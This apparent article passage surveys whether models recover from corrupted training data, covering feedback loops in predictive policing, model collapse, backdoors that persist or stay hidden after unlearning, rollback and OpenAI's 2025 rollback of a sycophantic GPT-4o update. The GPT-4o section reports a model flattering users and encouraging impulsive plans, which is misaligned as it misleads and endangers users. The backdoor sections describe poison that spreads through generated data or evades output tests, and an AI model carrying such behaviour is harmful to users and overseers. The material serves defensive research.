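Any single urn's share drifts away from its expected value before it settles. Ensign and colleagues cite a result that the final share is a random draw from a beta distribution set only by the starting records. If each side starts with one record, every final share from 0 to 100% is equally likely, so an urn with a clean history can still end up badly lopsided. If A starts with 11 records against 1, the chance that it ends with less than half is $(1/2)^{11}$, or about 1 in 2,000. If A starts with 510 against 500, its final share lies between about 47% and 54% in 19 cases out of 20.

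### Predictive policing

Ensign and colleagues used the urn to study software that sends police officers wherever past records predict crime. A visit adds a new record only if the officers find a crime. This makes the urn change more slowly but has no other effect as long as both areas have the same crime rate.

When the rates differ, the urn eventually sends officers on nearly all their visits to the area with the higher rate. If they find crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B, that area is B, although it has just 52% of the crime. This happens whatever the starting records, so in a sense the urn does recover from false records for A, but extremely slowly. Leaving random variation aside, B's records grow as the 1.1th power of A's. If A started with 11 records and B with 1, B would catch up when each area had about 285 billion records.

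The researchers also ran simulations based on police records and estimated drug use in Oakland, California. In one, the two areas with the most records started with 609 and 379 records. Estimated drug use implied that the first area should get 56.7% of visits, but the urn model ended up sending officers there almost every time. The researchers also simulated PredPol, a commercial system, for a year at a time. Its results varied widely and did not settle at the correct share. The simulated crimes were artificial, so the results show how the method can fail but do not measure what happened in Oakland.

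Their correction gives more weight to records that officers were less likely to collect. With 11 records against 1, officers visit A with probability 11/12 and B with probability 1/12. If a discovery counts as 12/11 of a record in A and as 12 records in B, then each visit adds one record to each area on average, assuming equal crime rates. The ten false records then have less and less effect, and after 1,000 visits A's share is about 50.2%.

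Ensign and colleagues mainly used a version that discards records at random. If officers go to A 90% of the time, the program discards 90% of the discoveries from A and 10% of those from B. With this change, the simulated urns approached the correct shares, and PredPol's predictions fluctuated around them.

The correction gives noisy estimates for areas that officers rarely visit, because the few records from those areas get very large weights. If officers never visit an area, or the lender refuses a whole group, there are no records to weight. The correction also assumes that officers find crime at its true rate wherever they go, which Ensign and colleagues consider doubtful.

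### Exploration and independent labels

A system explores when it sometimes acts against its own recommendation to see what happens. Suppose the inspector chooses at random on a share $\varepsilon$ of visits and follows the records on the rest. The expected gap between A's share and one half then shrinks roughly as

$$N^{-\varepsilon}$$

where $N$ is the total number of records. If half of the visits are random, halving the gap takes four times as many records. If a tenth are random, it takes about 1,000 times as many, because the other nine tenths keep reproducing the old imbalance. The inspector would do much better to estimate the rates from the random visits alone, or to weight all the records as Ensign and colleagues did.

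*Adaptive Bounded Exploration and Intermediate Actions for Data Debiasing* (2025) proposes that a lender explore by approving a few applicants who fall below its current threshold but above a lower limit. In the paper's model, a lender that never explores can end up with a threshold that is too high. Exploration costs money, and the lower limit contains the losses. But if bad data have pushed a group below that limit, its members still get no loans.

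Independent labels arrive regardless of what the model decides. In policing, residents' reports are an example. If the urn model gives these reports any weight, the starting records no longer affect the long-run share, so the effect of ten false records eventually fades. Some of the runaway effect remains, however. With equal weight on reports and discoveries, the model's equations give the busiest Oakland area about 60% of visits instead of 56.7%.

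The model's own guesses are a poor substitute for real outcomes. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (2024) tested credit-scoring models trained partly on rejected applicants, using predictions in place of the missing repayment records. The best models used only about 3% or 9% of these predicted labels, depending on the measure, because the predictions were noisy and using too many did harm.

If an email provider routinely delivered a small random sample of suspected spam to the inbox, the filter might correct its mistake about the charity on its own. But staff would be responsible for the recovery if they started the sampling after noticing a problem.

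### When a model writes its own training data

A generative model can produce the training examples themselves, for instance when its text ends up on web pages that developers later collect. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) defines model collapse as the decline in performance as successive models train on more and more generated data.

A simple equation shows when an old error should persist, grow or fade. Let $e_t$ be the error after round $t$, and let $\alpha$ be the share of the next round's data that comes from an independent source. The rest comes from the model. Then

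$$e_{t+1} = (1-\alpha)\,g\,e_t + \delta$$

where $g$ is the factor by which the model exaggerates errors it has already learned, and $\delta$ is the new error that each round adds. With no independent data, $g = 1$ and $\delta = 0$, the error stays the same forever. If $(1-\alpha)g$ is above 1, it grows. If it is below 1, the effect of early corruption fades, although new errors still keep the total above zero.

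With $g = 1$, the error settles at $\delta/\alpha$. If a fifth of the data are independent, that is five times the error added per round. Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, proved a bound of the same form for a growing dataset that receives $m$ examples labelled by people and $k$ labelled by the model in each round. The model's bias never exceeds

$$\frac{m+k}{m}\,\delta$$

where $\delta$ is now the most by which training can make the model more biased than its data.

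How a model chooses its outputs affects how much it exaggerates a skew in its training data. Taori and Hashimoto give the example of a set of photographs where nothing distinguishes doctors from nurses and two thirds of the labels are "nurse". A model that always gives the likelier answer labels every new photograph "nurse", so the next dataset is more skewed than the last. A model that picks its answers at random in the learned proportions keeps the share at two thirds, which avoids increasing the skew but does not correct it.

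### Errors that persist

Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, gave language models traits such as a mystical tone, superstitious optimism and misalignment, then tracked those traits over many rounds of training. In each round of ordinary fine-tuning, the researchers trained a fresh copy of the original model on text from the previous round's model, so a trait could survive only through the text.

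With enough data, the mystical tone stayed at about the same level for at least 20 rounds. Other traits mostly persisted or faded. When the models wrote free-form documents instead of answers to users, a trait grew clearly in only 12 of 270 runs. Growth was also sensitive to the number of starting examples. Superstitious optimism increased in some runs that started from 24 examples, but nearly vanished by the sixth round when there were 26.

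This suggests that runaway growth is unlikely in ordinary fine-tuning, but it is little evidence that errors disappear. The loop contained no fresh data to contradict the trait, and an established trait could last as long as the researchers followed it.

### Errors that grow

Roe and colleagues found that traits grew reliably when they switched from ordinary fine-tuning to preference training with DPO, using the latest model's answers as the preferred ones and the original model's as the rejected ones. Superstitious optimism and the mystical tone increased over the rounds, in some runs to an extreme level, when each round continued from the previous round's weights. They mostly did not increase when each round restarted from the original model.

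Of these experiments, this one is the closest to continual learning, and it suggests that carrying the weights forward can turn a stable trait into a growing one. But the set-up assumes that users always prefer the newest model's answers, so every round pushes the model in the same direction. Real users would presumably object at some point, especially since the sentences in these runs became short and repetitive.

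Taori and Hashimoto measured how bias grew in a model that labels people and activities in photographs. For activities where about 70% of the original labels were "female", the first model predicted "female" 90% of the time. After 16 rounds of feedback, the figure rose to 97% when models supplied 80% of the new labels, and to 95% when they supplied half. Most of the increase therefore came before any feedback. The theoretical bound was five times the first model's 20-point exaggeration, or 100 points, which is too large to be useful.

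In a second experiment, half the images were dogs and the classifier reproduced that share almost exactly. Models supplied 80% of the new labels, yet the share of images it predicted to be dogs rose by only 0.8 percentage points over 90 rounds. The first experiment had the same amount of feedback, so the results differed mainly because of how much each model exaggerated the proportions in its data.

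*The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin, 2026) tracked gender bias in a 500-million-parameter language model over five rounds of training. In each round, the model read the openings of about 28,000 professional biographies, wrote the rest and trained on the result. A measure of how differently it recognised men's and women's occupations rose from 13.2 to 15.8 in the first round, while its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, barely changed. By the fifth round, the bias measure had reached 19.4 and the MMLU score had fallen from 42% to 32% (random guessing would score 25%).

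The researchers measured perplexity on each round's own training text, and model-written text is easier for a similar model to predict. Perplexity improved throughout, which could have falsely reassured a developer.

Restarting from earlier weights in each round held the final bias measure to 17.9. With a different way of generating the biographies, however, the restarted models ended up more biased (18.9) than the continuously trained one (13.5). By then the continuously trained model did no better than guessing on MMLU, so its lower bias is little evidence of recovery.

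A planted behaviour can also stay hidden before it grows. In *As Student Rollouts Continue, Visual Backdoors Keep Growing*, Fu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained models on their own answers with guidance from a poisoned model. The backdoor's success rate stayed near zero until it passed a threshold, then rose to almost 100%.

### Errors that fade

Wang, Niu and Li (2026), in *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?*, asked directly whether later rounds can correct a model that started on biased data. In their setting, each round adds new real data and new output from the latest model to everything collected before. If the real data keep the same bias, the model converges to that bias. If the bias in the new real data fades, the model converges to the truth, and after $t$ rounds its error is at most proportional to

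$$t^{-\min(p,\,q,\,\alpha)}$$

apart from a logarithmic factor in some cases. Here $p$ describes how fast the method learns from clean data, $q$ how fast the bias in new data fades, and $\alpha$ is again the share of real data. In the spam filter's case the bias stops altogether after the second week, so $q$ sets no limit. But with a real share of 10%, halving the guaranteed error can take about 1,000 times as many rounds. That is the same figure as for the inspector who explores on a tenth of visits, because in both cases the accumulated data keep reproducing old mistakes.

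The researchers tested this on simulated data with a small bias that faded over 2,000 rounds, and the error shrank at about the predicted rates. The loop corrected an early error, though only in a one-dimensional problem.

Their language-model experiment was more realistic but did not start with a bias. They trained a model with 125 million parameters for 50 rounds, carrying the weights forward from each round to the next. The model's output lost almost all its variety when it was given no real text after the start. When 10% of the text in each round was real, the output stayed varied and the model's predictions of unseen text kept improving. So a modest supply of real data can prevent collapse, but they did not test whether it would also repair early damage.

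Other theoretical work is broadly consistent with this. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) lists proofs that mixing in clean data mitigates collapse in many kinds of models. According to *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026), stability depends on the share of real data, the growth of the dataset and the quality of the first model, so a poor first model can still reduce stability.

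*Context Collapse* (2026) cites a less encouraging result, a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving further. This need not contradict Wang, Niu and Li, because their synthetic data get better as the model does, while a source that stays flawed would keep the error above some minimum. *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) shows that image generators can drift from the true data even when every round includes a fixed share of fresh real data, because a single source of error in the method is enough to cause drift. That error is part of $\delta$ in the simple equation.

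A training set with enough real data overall can also have too little for particular skills or groups. Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning*, found that generated data improved the skills a model already had and made its weak ones worse. Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024), in *Fairness Feedback Loops*, saw a minority group vanish from a chain of models trained on each other's output. Choosing training batches that represented every group reduced the harm.

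Backdoors often don't appear in the data a poisoned model generates, because few ordinary questions touch on them. Liang, Ye and colleagues (*Virus Infection Attack on LLMs*, 2025) poisoned language models and had them answer ordinary questions to produce training data for new models. Less than 0.1% of the answers contained the poison, however heavily the researchers had poisoned the first model. Among more than 4 million questions in public datasets, at most 0.24% in any dataset touched on the poisoned topics. The researchers also designed poison that did spread, so this protection is unreliable against a determined attacker.

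A new model trained on those answers would start almost free of the backdoor. But a continual learner keeps its old weights, so the backdoor can remain even when every training example it generates is harmless.

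## When to let the model keep learning and when to roll it back

If the email provider discovers the bad week soon after it ends, it can let the filter keep training on ordinary mail, or it can intervene. Waiting takes no work and doesn't require knowing which labels were wrong. Most other remedies need records the provider may not have kept.

| Remedy | What the operator needs | Main cost | What it guarantees |
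|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | Later data that contradict the error | Wrong decisions in the meantime | Nothing |
| Learning-rate reset | Control of the training schedule | Disturbs the whole network | Nothing |
| Targeted corrective training | Knowledge of the error, and examples with the right answers | Finding and labelling the examples | Nothing beyond the cases tested |
| Approximate unlearning | The bad examples, or the trigger | A fraction of the original training, often some accuracy | Usually nothing |
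| Rollback, then training again on the good data | Weights saved before the bad data, and the good data since | An older model for a while, and repeated training | A clean-history model, if no bad data remain |
| Retraining without the bad data | All the training data, and a complete list of the bad examples | The full cost of training | A clean-history model, if the list is complete |

Rollback requires little retraining only if someone notices the fault early. If the provider finds the bad second week in week 4, it restores the weights from the end of week 1 and trains again on about two weeks of mail. If it finds the fault after two years, it has to repeat 102 of the 104 weeks, which is almost as much training as starting from scratch. The faulty filter also influenced some of that mail's labels.

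Neither a learning-rate reset nor corrective training requires saved weights. But the reset worked less well in Pawlak's image networks when only some classes had been corrupted, and behaviour suppressed by corrective training can return if similar bad data arrive.

### Counting the wrong decisions

Suppose the filter makes 10,000 decisions a day, and on the first clean day its error rate is 20 percentage points higher than a clean-history filter's. If this extra error halves every five days, the number of extra wrong decisions over the whole recovery is about

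$$10{,}000 \times 0.20 \times \frac{5}{\ln 2} \approx 14{,}400$$

The last factor is about 7.2, so the recovery costs as much as 7.2 days at the starting error rate.

Alternatively, the provider could use an older filter for two days while it trains a corrected one. If the older filter's error rate is 3 points higher than a clean-history filter's, it would make $10{,}000 \times 0.03 \times 2 = 600$ extra wrong decisions in those two days, 1/24 as many as waiting would cause.

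Waiting looks even worse if the filter never fully recovers. A permanent remainder of 2% adds 200 wrong decisions a day, or another 14,400 in 72 days. Even if the provider could not train a corrected filter and had to keep the older one, which would add 300 wrong decisions a day, waiting would lead to fewer wrong decisions in total only after 144 days.

If the provider notices late, the comparison changes because it can no longer avoid the mistakes already made. After 25 days the extra error has fallen to about 0.6%, and the rest of the recovery will add only about 450 wrong decisions. That is fewer than two days on the older filter would add, and by then the older filter may also be more than 3 points worse. But this holds only if the extra error is heading towards zero. If an extra error of 2% remains, waiting again leads to more wrong decisions than rollback within a day.

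A small amount of remaining damage is hard to detect. If a mail filter with a clean history makes mistakes on 5% of messages and one recovering from corrupted updates makes mistakes on 7%, the provider would have to check about 2,200 messages from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

The calculation also treats all wrong decisions alike. The 2% might all be mail from a few senders, who would lose every message. If the remaining damage is a backdoor, the harm depends on how often the spammers use it, which the error rate on ordinary mail doesn't measure.

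### Does approximate unlearning remove poison?

Machine unlearning is meant to remove the influence of particular training examples from a trained model. Exact methods produce the model that retraining without those examples would have produced. Approximate methods are designed to produce a similar model with less computation.

Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested eight approximate unlearning methods under generous conditions. They poisoned about 1.5–2.5% of the training data for an image classifier and for a GPT-2 model fine-tuned to judge film reviews. They ran each method with the complete list of poisoned examples and up to 10% of the computing power used in the original training. No method removed every kind of poison as well as retraining did.

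One of the eight methods is close to waiting, since it only continues training on the remaining clean examples. It worked well against poison designed to lower general accuracy. With 1,250 poisoned images, the classifier's accuracy was 69.6%, and ten more passes through the clean data raised it to 86.7%, compared with 89.2% for retraining. But continued training typically failed against poison that targeted particular inputs, even while general accuracy stayed high. Gradient ascent, which reverses the updates from the bad examples, reduced the effect of targeted poison in the image classifier, but when used against the poison aimed at general accuracy, it lowered the classifier's accuracy to chance.

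The researchers also devised a more sensitive test. They added faint random noise $\xi$ to some training images, without changing the labels. The noise doesn't noticeably affect accuracy, but the model's weights pick up a trace of it. To measure the trace, they computed the gradient $g$ of the loss with respect to the original image's pixels, and then

$$I = \frac{g \cdot \xi}{\epsilon\,\lVert g \rVert}$$

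where $\epsilon$ is the strength of the noise. For a model that never trained on the noise, $I$ averages zero. After unlearning, it was often still measurably above zero, even when a standard test had found almost no trace of the deleted images.

Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest that clean training fails to undo targeted poison because the poison moves the weights further than ordinary examples do, and in directions that clean examples hardly affect. In a simple linear model, they found that updates on clean data were almost at right angles to the change needed to undo the poison. The weight of "KX-41" in the spam filter is an extreme case of this. The researchers did not confirm this explanation in a full network.

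An operator rarely has a complete list of the bad examples. According to *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026), existing methods get much worse when the operator has identified less than 80% of the manipulated data. Even retraining then fails, because the new model also learns from the bad examples the operator missed.

Retraining from scratch can fail badly when the defender has found only some of the poisoned data. In *Forgetting by Rewriting*, Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors by poisoning 1% of CIFAR-10's training images, and assumed that the defender had found a tenth of the poisoned ones. Retraining without that tenth left attack success rates of 76–100% for three kinds of trigger, about the same as before.

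A small edit to one layer appeared to do much better. It removed the directions in the network's internal activity that separated the known poisoned images from clean ones, and attack success fell to 1.5–7.8%. However, after an edit to the last layer, a single training step on 120 clean and 8 poisoned images raised attack success to 76–100%. The same step left a clean model at 1–2%, so the edit had only hidden the backdoor.

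Bhattacharjee and colleagues also prove that no test of a model's outputs can establish that it has forgotten something. For any model, it is possible to build another that gives the same output for every input but still contains all the old features, connected to the output by weights of zero. The two-weight spam filter was in this state when $b$ reached zero and $a$ did not. The proof also applies to a model that seems to have recovered on its own.

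The best evidence in favour of approximate unlearning comes from cases in which the defender knows the trigger. Abdelraheem, Favero and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition*, worked with CLIP, a large pretrained model that relates images to text. They took a backdoored model with weights $\theta_b$ and strengthened the backdoor by training a copy on 2,000 images with the trigger. This gave new weights $\theta_{b+t}$, and the difference between the two sets of weights is an estimate of what the backdoor changed. They then moved the original weights in the opposite direction:

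$$\hat{\theta} = \theta_b - \alpha\,(\theta_{b+t} - \theta_b)$$

The factor $\alpha$ sets the size of the correction. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the correction cut the success rate of a BadNets backdoor from 93.6% to 2.0%, while accuracy on clean images fell from 67.2% to 63.9%. On average, the method removed 99% of the backdoor and kept 96% of the clean accuracy. The method fits Zhu and colleagues' conclusion that a repair should move the weights directly against the change the backdoor made. But these figures describe the models' outputs, so they do not rule out that part of the backdoor remains hidden in the model. An email provider could use the method if it had found "KX-41" in the spammers' messages.

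*MUBox* (2025), a set of standard tests for unlearning, found that success at removing identified poison also depended on the type and setting of the attack. When the number of wrong labels rose from 2,500 to 5,000, one method could no longer preserve the classifier's accuracy.

An attacker can also exploit the repair. *Hard to Forget* (2021) describes poison that slows unlearning so much that it no longer saves computation over retraining. In *Hidden Poison*, the attacker adds harmful examples together with others that cancel their effect, then asks the operator to delete the second group, which sets off the attack. An operator who removes only part of a suspicious batch could set off such an attack by accident.

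### Making exact removal cheaper

An operator can reduce the computation needed for exact removal by planning for it in advance. In SISA, a method that Bourtoule and colleagues introduced in 2021, the operator divides the training data into separate parts called shards, trains one model on each, and combines the models' answers, for example by majority vote. A bad example affects only the model trained on its shard, so the operator can delete the example and retrain only that model.

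Suppose the email provider divides its users into ten equal groups and trains a filter on each group's mail. If all the false reports about "KX-41" come from accounts in one group, the provider can remove their effect by retraining only that group's filter, which takes a tenth of the compute of full retraining. Until that filter is retrained, the other nine can outvote it.

The saving disappears if the bad examples are spread out. When $m$ bad examples fall at random into $K$ shards, the expected number of shards affected is

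$$K\left[1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{K}\right)^m\right]$$

With ten shards, ten bad examples affect 6.5 shards on average, and 50 affect nearly all of them. A faulty rule that mislabels invoices for every user would corrupt all ten filters. The provider would then save work only if it had kept earlier weights for each filter and could restart all ten from just before the fault. Each filter also learns from only a tenth of the mail, which may lower its accuracy.

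In Bhattacharjee and colleagues' tests, SISA was 4 to 14 times faster than retraining. Their own exact method was 52 to 70 times faster, but it works only for models whose weights come from a formula. A fixed network turns each input into a list of features $\phi$, and only the last layer, $W$, learns from the operator's data:

$$W = (G + \lambda I)^{-1}B, \qquad G = \sum \phi\,\phi^{\top}, \qquad B = \sum \phi\,y^{\top}$$

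Here $y$ is the label, $I$ is the identity matrix and $\lambda$ is a constant that keeps the weights small. The data enter only through the two sums, so the order of training doesn't matter. To delete an example, the operator subtracts its terms and solves the equation again. A provider that kept a separate pair of sums for each week could subtract the bad week's sums without working out which labels were wrong.

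The disadvantage is that the features can never adapt to new data. The method reached only 49% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with hand-designed features, compared with 98% using features from a pretrained network. In the second case, though, it can't remove anything the network learned during pretraining.

### Detecting a bad update

Pawlak and colleagues propose making rollback a routine part of continual learning. Before each task, the training program saves the model's weights. After the task, it tests how the network has changed. If the change looks suspicious, the program restores the saved weights and moves on to the next task.

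The test runs a task's images through two versions of the network, from before and after training on that task, and measures how far the average activity in each layer has moved. The running total of these distances across layers rose more steeply for poisoned tasks than for clean ones. The test uses an early task, assumed to be clean, as its baseline and flags any steeper rise as a sign of poisoning.

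This caught 80% of attacks that blurred or otherwise distorted every class in a task, and 60% of those that distorted only half the classes. It classified 92.3% of tasks correctly in the first case and 86.2% in the second. But 92% of the tasks were clean, so a program that never raised an alarm would have about matched the first figure and beaten the second. The percentages fit a test of 65 tasks, five of them poisoned. If so, the program caught four attacks and raised four false alarms in the first case, and caught three attacks and raised seven false alarms in the second.

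With that many false alarms, discarding every suspicious task would waste good data. An operator could instead restore the old weights and set the data aside for someone to inspect. The method is also weakest when the model is new, because it needs a clean early task to set its threshold. If the first weeks of updates are corrupt, the method may learn to treat corrupt updates as normal.

A simpler check is to test the model on examples held back from training, known as a validation set. In continual learning, the operator usually takes these examples from the newest batch, so any fault in the batch affects them too. Suppose invoices make up 10% of mail, and the faulty rule labels all of them as spam. The filter learns to block invoices, but the invoices in the validation set are also labeled as spam. The test finds no errors on them, although the filter is now wrong about 10% of all mail.

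In Pawlak and colleagues' experiments, networks trained on distorted images also did reasonably well on validation images with the same distortion, but much worse on clean ones. The operator would not have had those clean images or known what accuracy to expect on an unfamiliar task. An older set of carefully checked mail would expose the invoice error, but it would expose the backdoor only if it happened to contain "KX-41".

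### GPT-4o and Tay

In April 2025, OpenAI rolled back an update that had made GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, flatter users and encourage their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25, and by Sunday saw that the model was not behaving as intended. That night, staff changed the model's standing instructions to limit the harm. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

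The update combined several changes, one of which rewarded the model for answers that users marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Its automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers felt something was slightly off, but no test measured flattery, and the company released the update.

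The user trial had a similar weakness to a validation set from a bad batch, because users' approval was both part of the training signal and a measure of success. More training on the same signal would probably not have helped. OpenAI wrote in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and was changing how it collected and used feedback. OpenAI updated GPT-4o in separate rounds, so this was not strictly continual learning, but the company had an earlier version ready to restore.

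Microsoft's chatbot Tay, launched in March 2016, is a less certain example, although people often say it learned bad behaviour from its users. Fortune (2016) reported at the launch that Microsoft had trained Tay on anonymised public data and that Tay would record its conversations to personalise its replies. eWeek reported in *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* that within hours Tay was repeating users' offensive messages and then producing its own. A Microsoft spokesperson blamed a coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's "commenting skills".

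These statements don't make clear whether the conversations changed Tay's weights. Tay might have been a fixed model that stored and reused what people wrote, in which case deleting the stored text would have repaired it. Tay is good evidence that people will attack a system that learns from them in public. We can't learn much from it about whether a network can recover, partly because Microsoft took it offline instead of letting it keep learning.

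### What European law will require

Article 15(4) of the European Union's AI Act, set out on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, covers high-risk AI systems that continue to learn after release, though it does not apply yet. Their developers must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs, and must address any such feedback loops with "appropriate mitigation measures". The same paragraph lists backup plans as one way to make a system robust, and such a plan could include a saved set of weights. Article 15(5) also requires measures against data poisoning where appropriate.

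On July 24, 2026, the EU published an amending regulation that postponed the rules for high-risk systems, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). Under the updated timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), the rules start to apply on December 2, 2027 for uses listed in Annex III, which include credit scoring and recruitment, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products.

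A spam filter is unlikely to count as high-risk, but the lender that refused a whole group because of early bad data would probably come under the rule. The Act does not specify whether the lender should wait or roll back. But if its refusals prevent it from getting the data that would correct the mistake, waiting alone would be hard to defend as mitigation.

### When waiting is defensible

Waiting for the model to recover is most reasonable when its mistakes do little harm in the meantime. An operator can let a spam filter recover slowly if it misfiles a few more newsletters, but not if it blocks hospital appointments. Operators can easily underestimate the harm, though, because the people most affected may never complain. For example, a charity whose yearly appeal goes to the spam folder would not know why donations fell.

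Later data must also contradict the error and come from a source the model does not control. This condition is hard to meet, and an operator who understands the error well enough to check whether it is met could often fix the problem sooner by collecting corrective examples. Pawlak and colleagues' blurred images and the spammers' backdoor, for instance, each require specific examples. The case for waiting is strongest with random label errors, because there is no particular mistake to correct and ordinary mail already supplies the right labels.

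Operators should let the model keep learning only if no one is attacking it, because an attacker can choose an error that ordinary data will never contradict. Operators can seldom rule out an attack. A burst of false "not spam" reports could come from a software fault or from spammers, and Gmail's experience suggests that large email services should expect attacks. Attackers also have more reason to try if they know that a provider usually waits instead of rolling back.

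Before waiting to see whether the model recovers, the operator should have a saved checkpoint from before the corruption, so that it can still roll the model back. This offers less protection than it seems to when the corruption happens early. The provider's only checkpoint from before the second week is a filter with one week of training, and it becomes more outdated every day. It may also contain an earlier fault that nobody has noticed.

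A deadline prevents a temporary decision to let the model keep learning from becoming permanent. If the provider expects an extra error of 20% to halve every five days, the extra error should be near 5% after ten days. A much higher figure would be a reason to roll back. A model can meet this target and still not recover, because its error may fall quickly at first and then level off. The provider therefore needs a second, later deadline for the remaining error, and enough checked mail to measure it.

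Finally, the operator needs a model with a clean history for comparison, or it cannot tell incomplete recovery from the ordinary difficulty of new mail. A provider that already has a good clean-history filter could simply use it. Otherwise, with less compute than a full-size filter needs, it can train two small filters on a sample of the mail, one with the bad week and one without, and see whether the gap in their performance closes. Neither would be good enough to replace the main filter, but together they would give an early estimate of how long recovery takes. The estimate may be too pessimistic for a large filter, because Harwani and Zheng's small image networks recovered less fully than their large ones.
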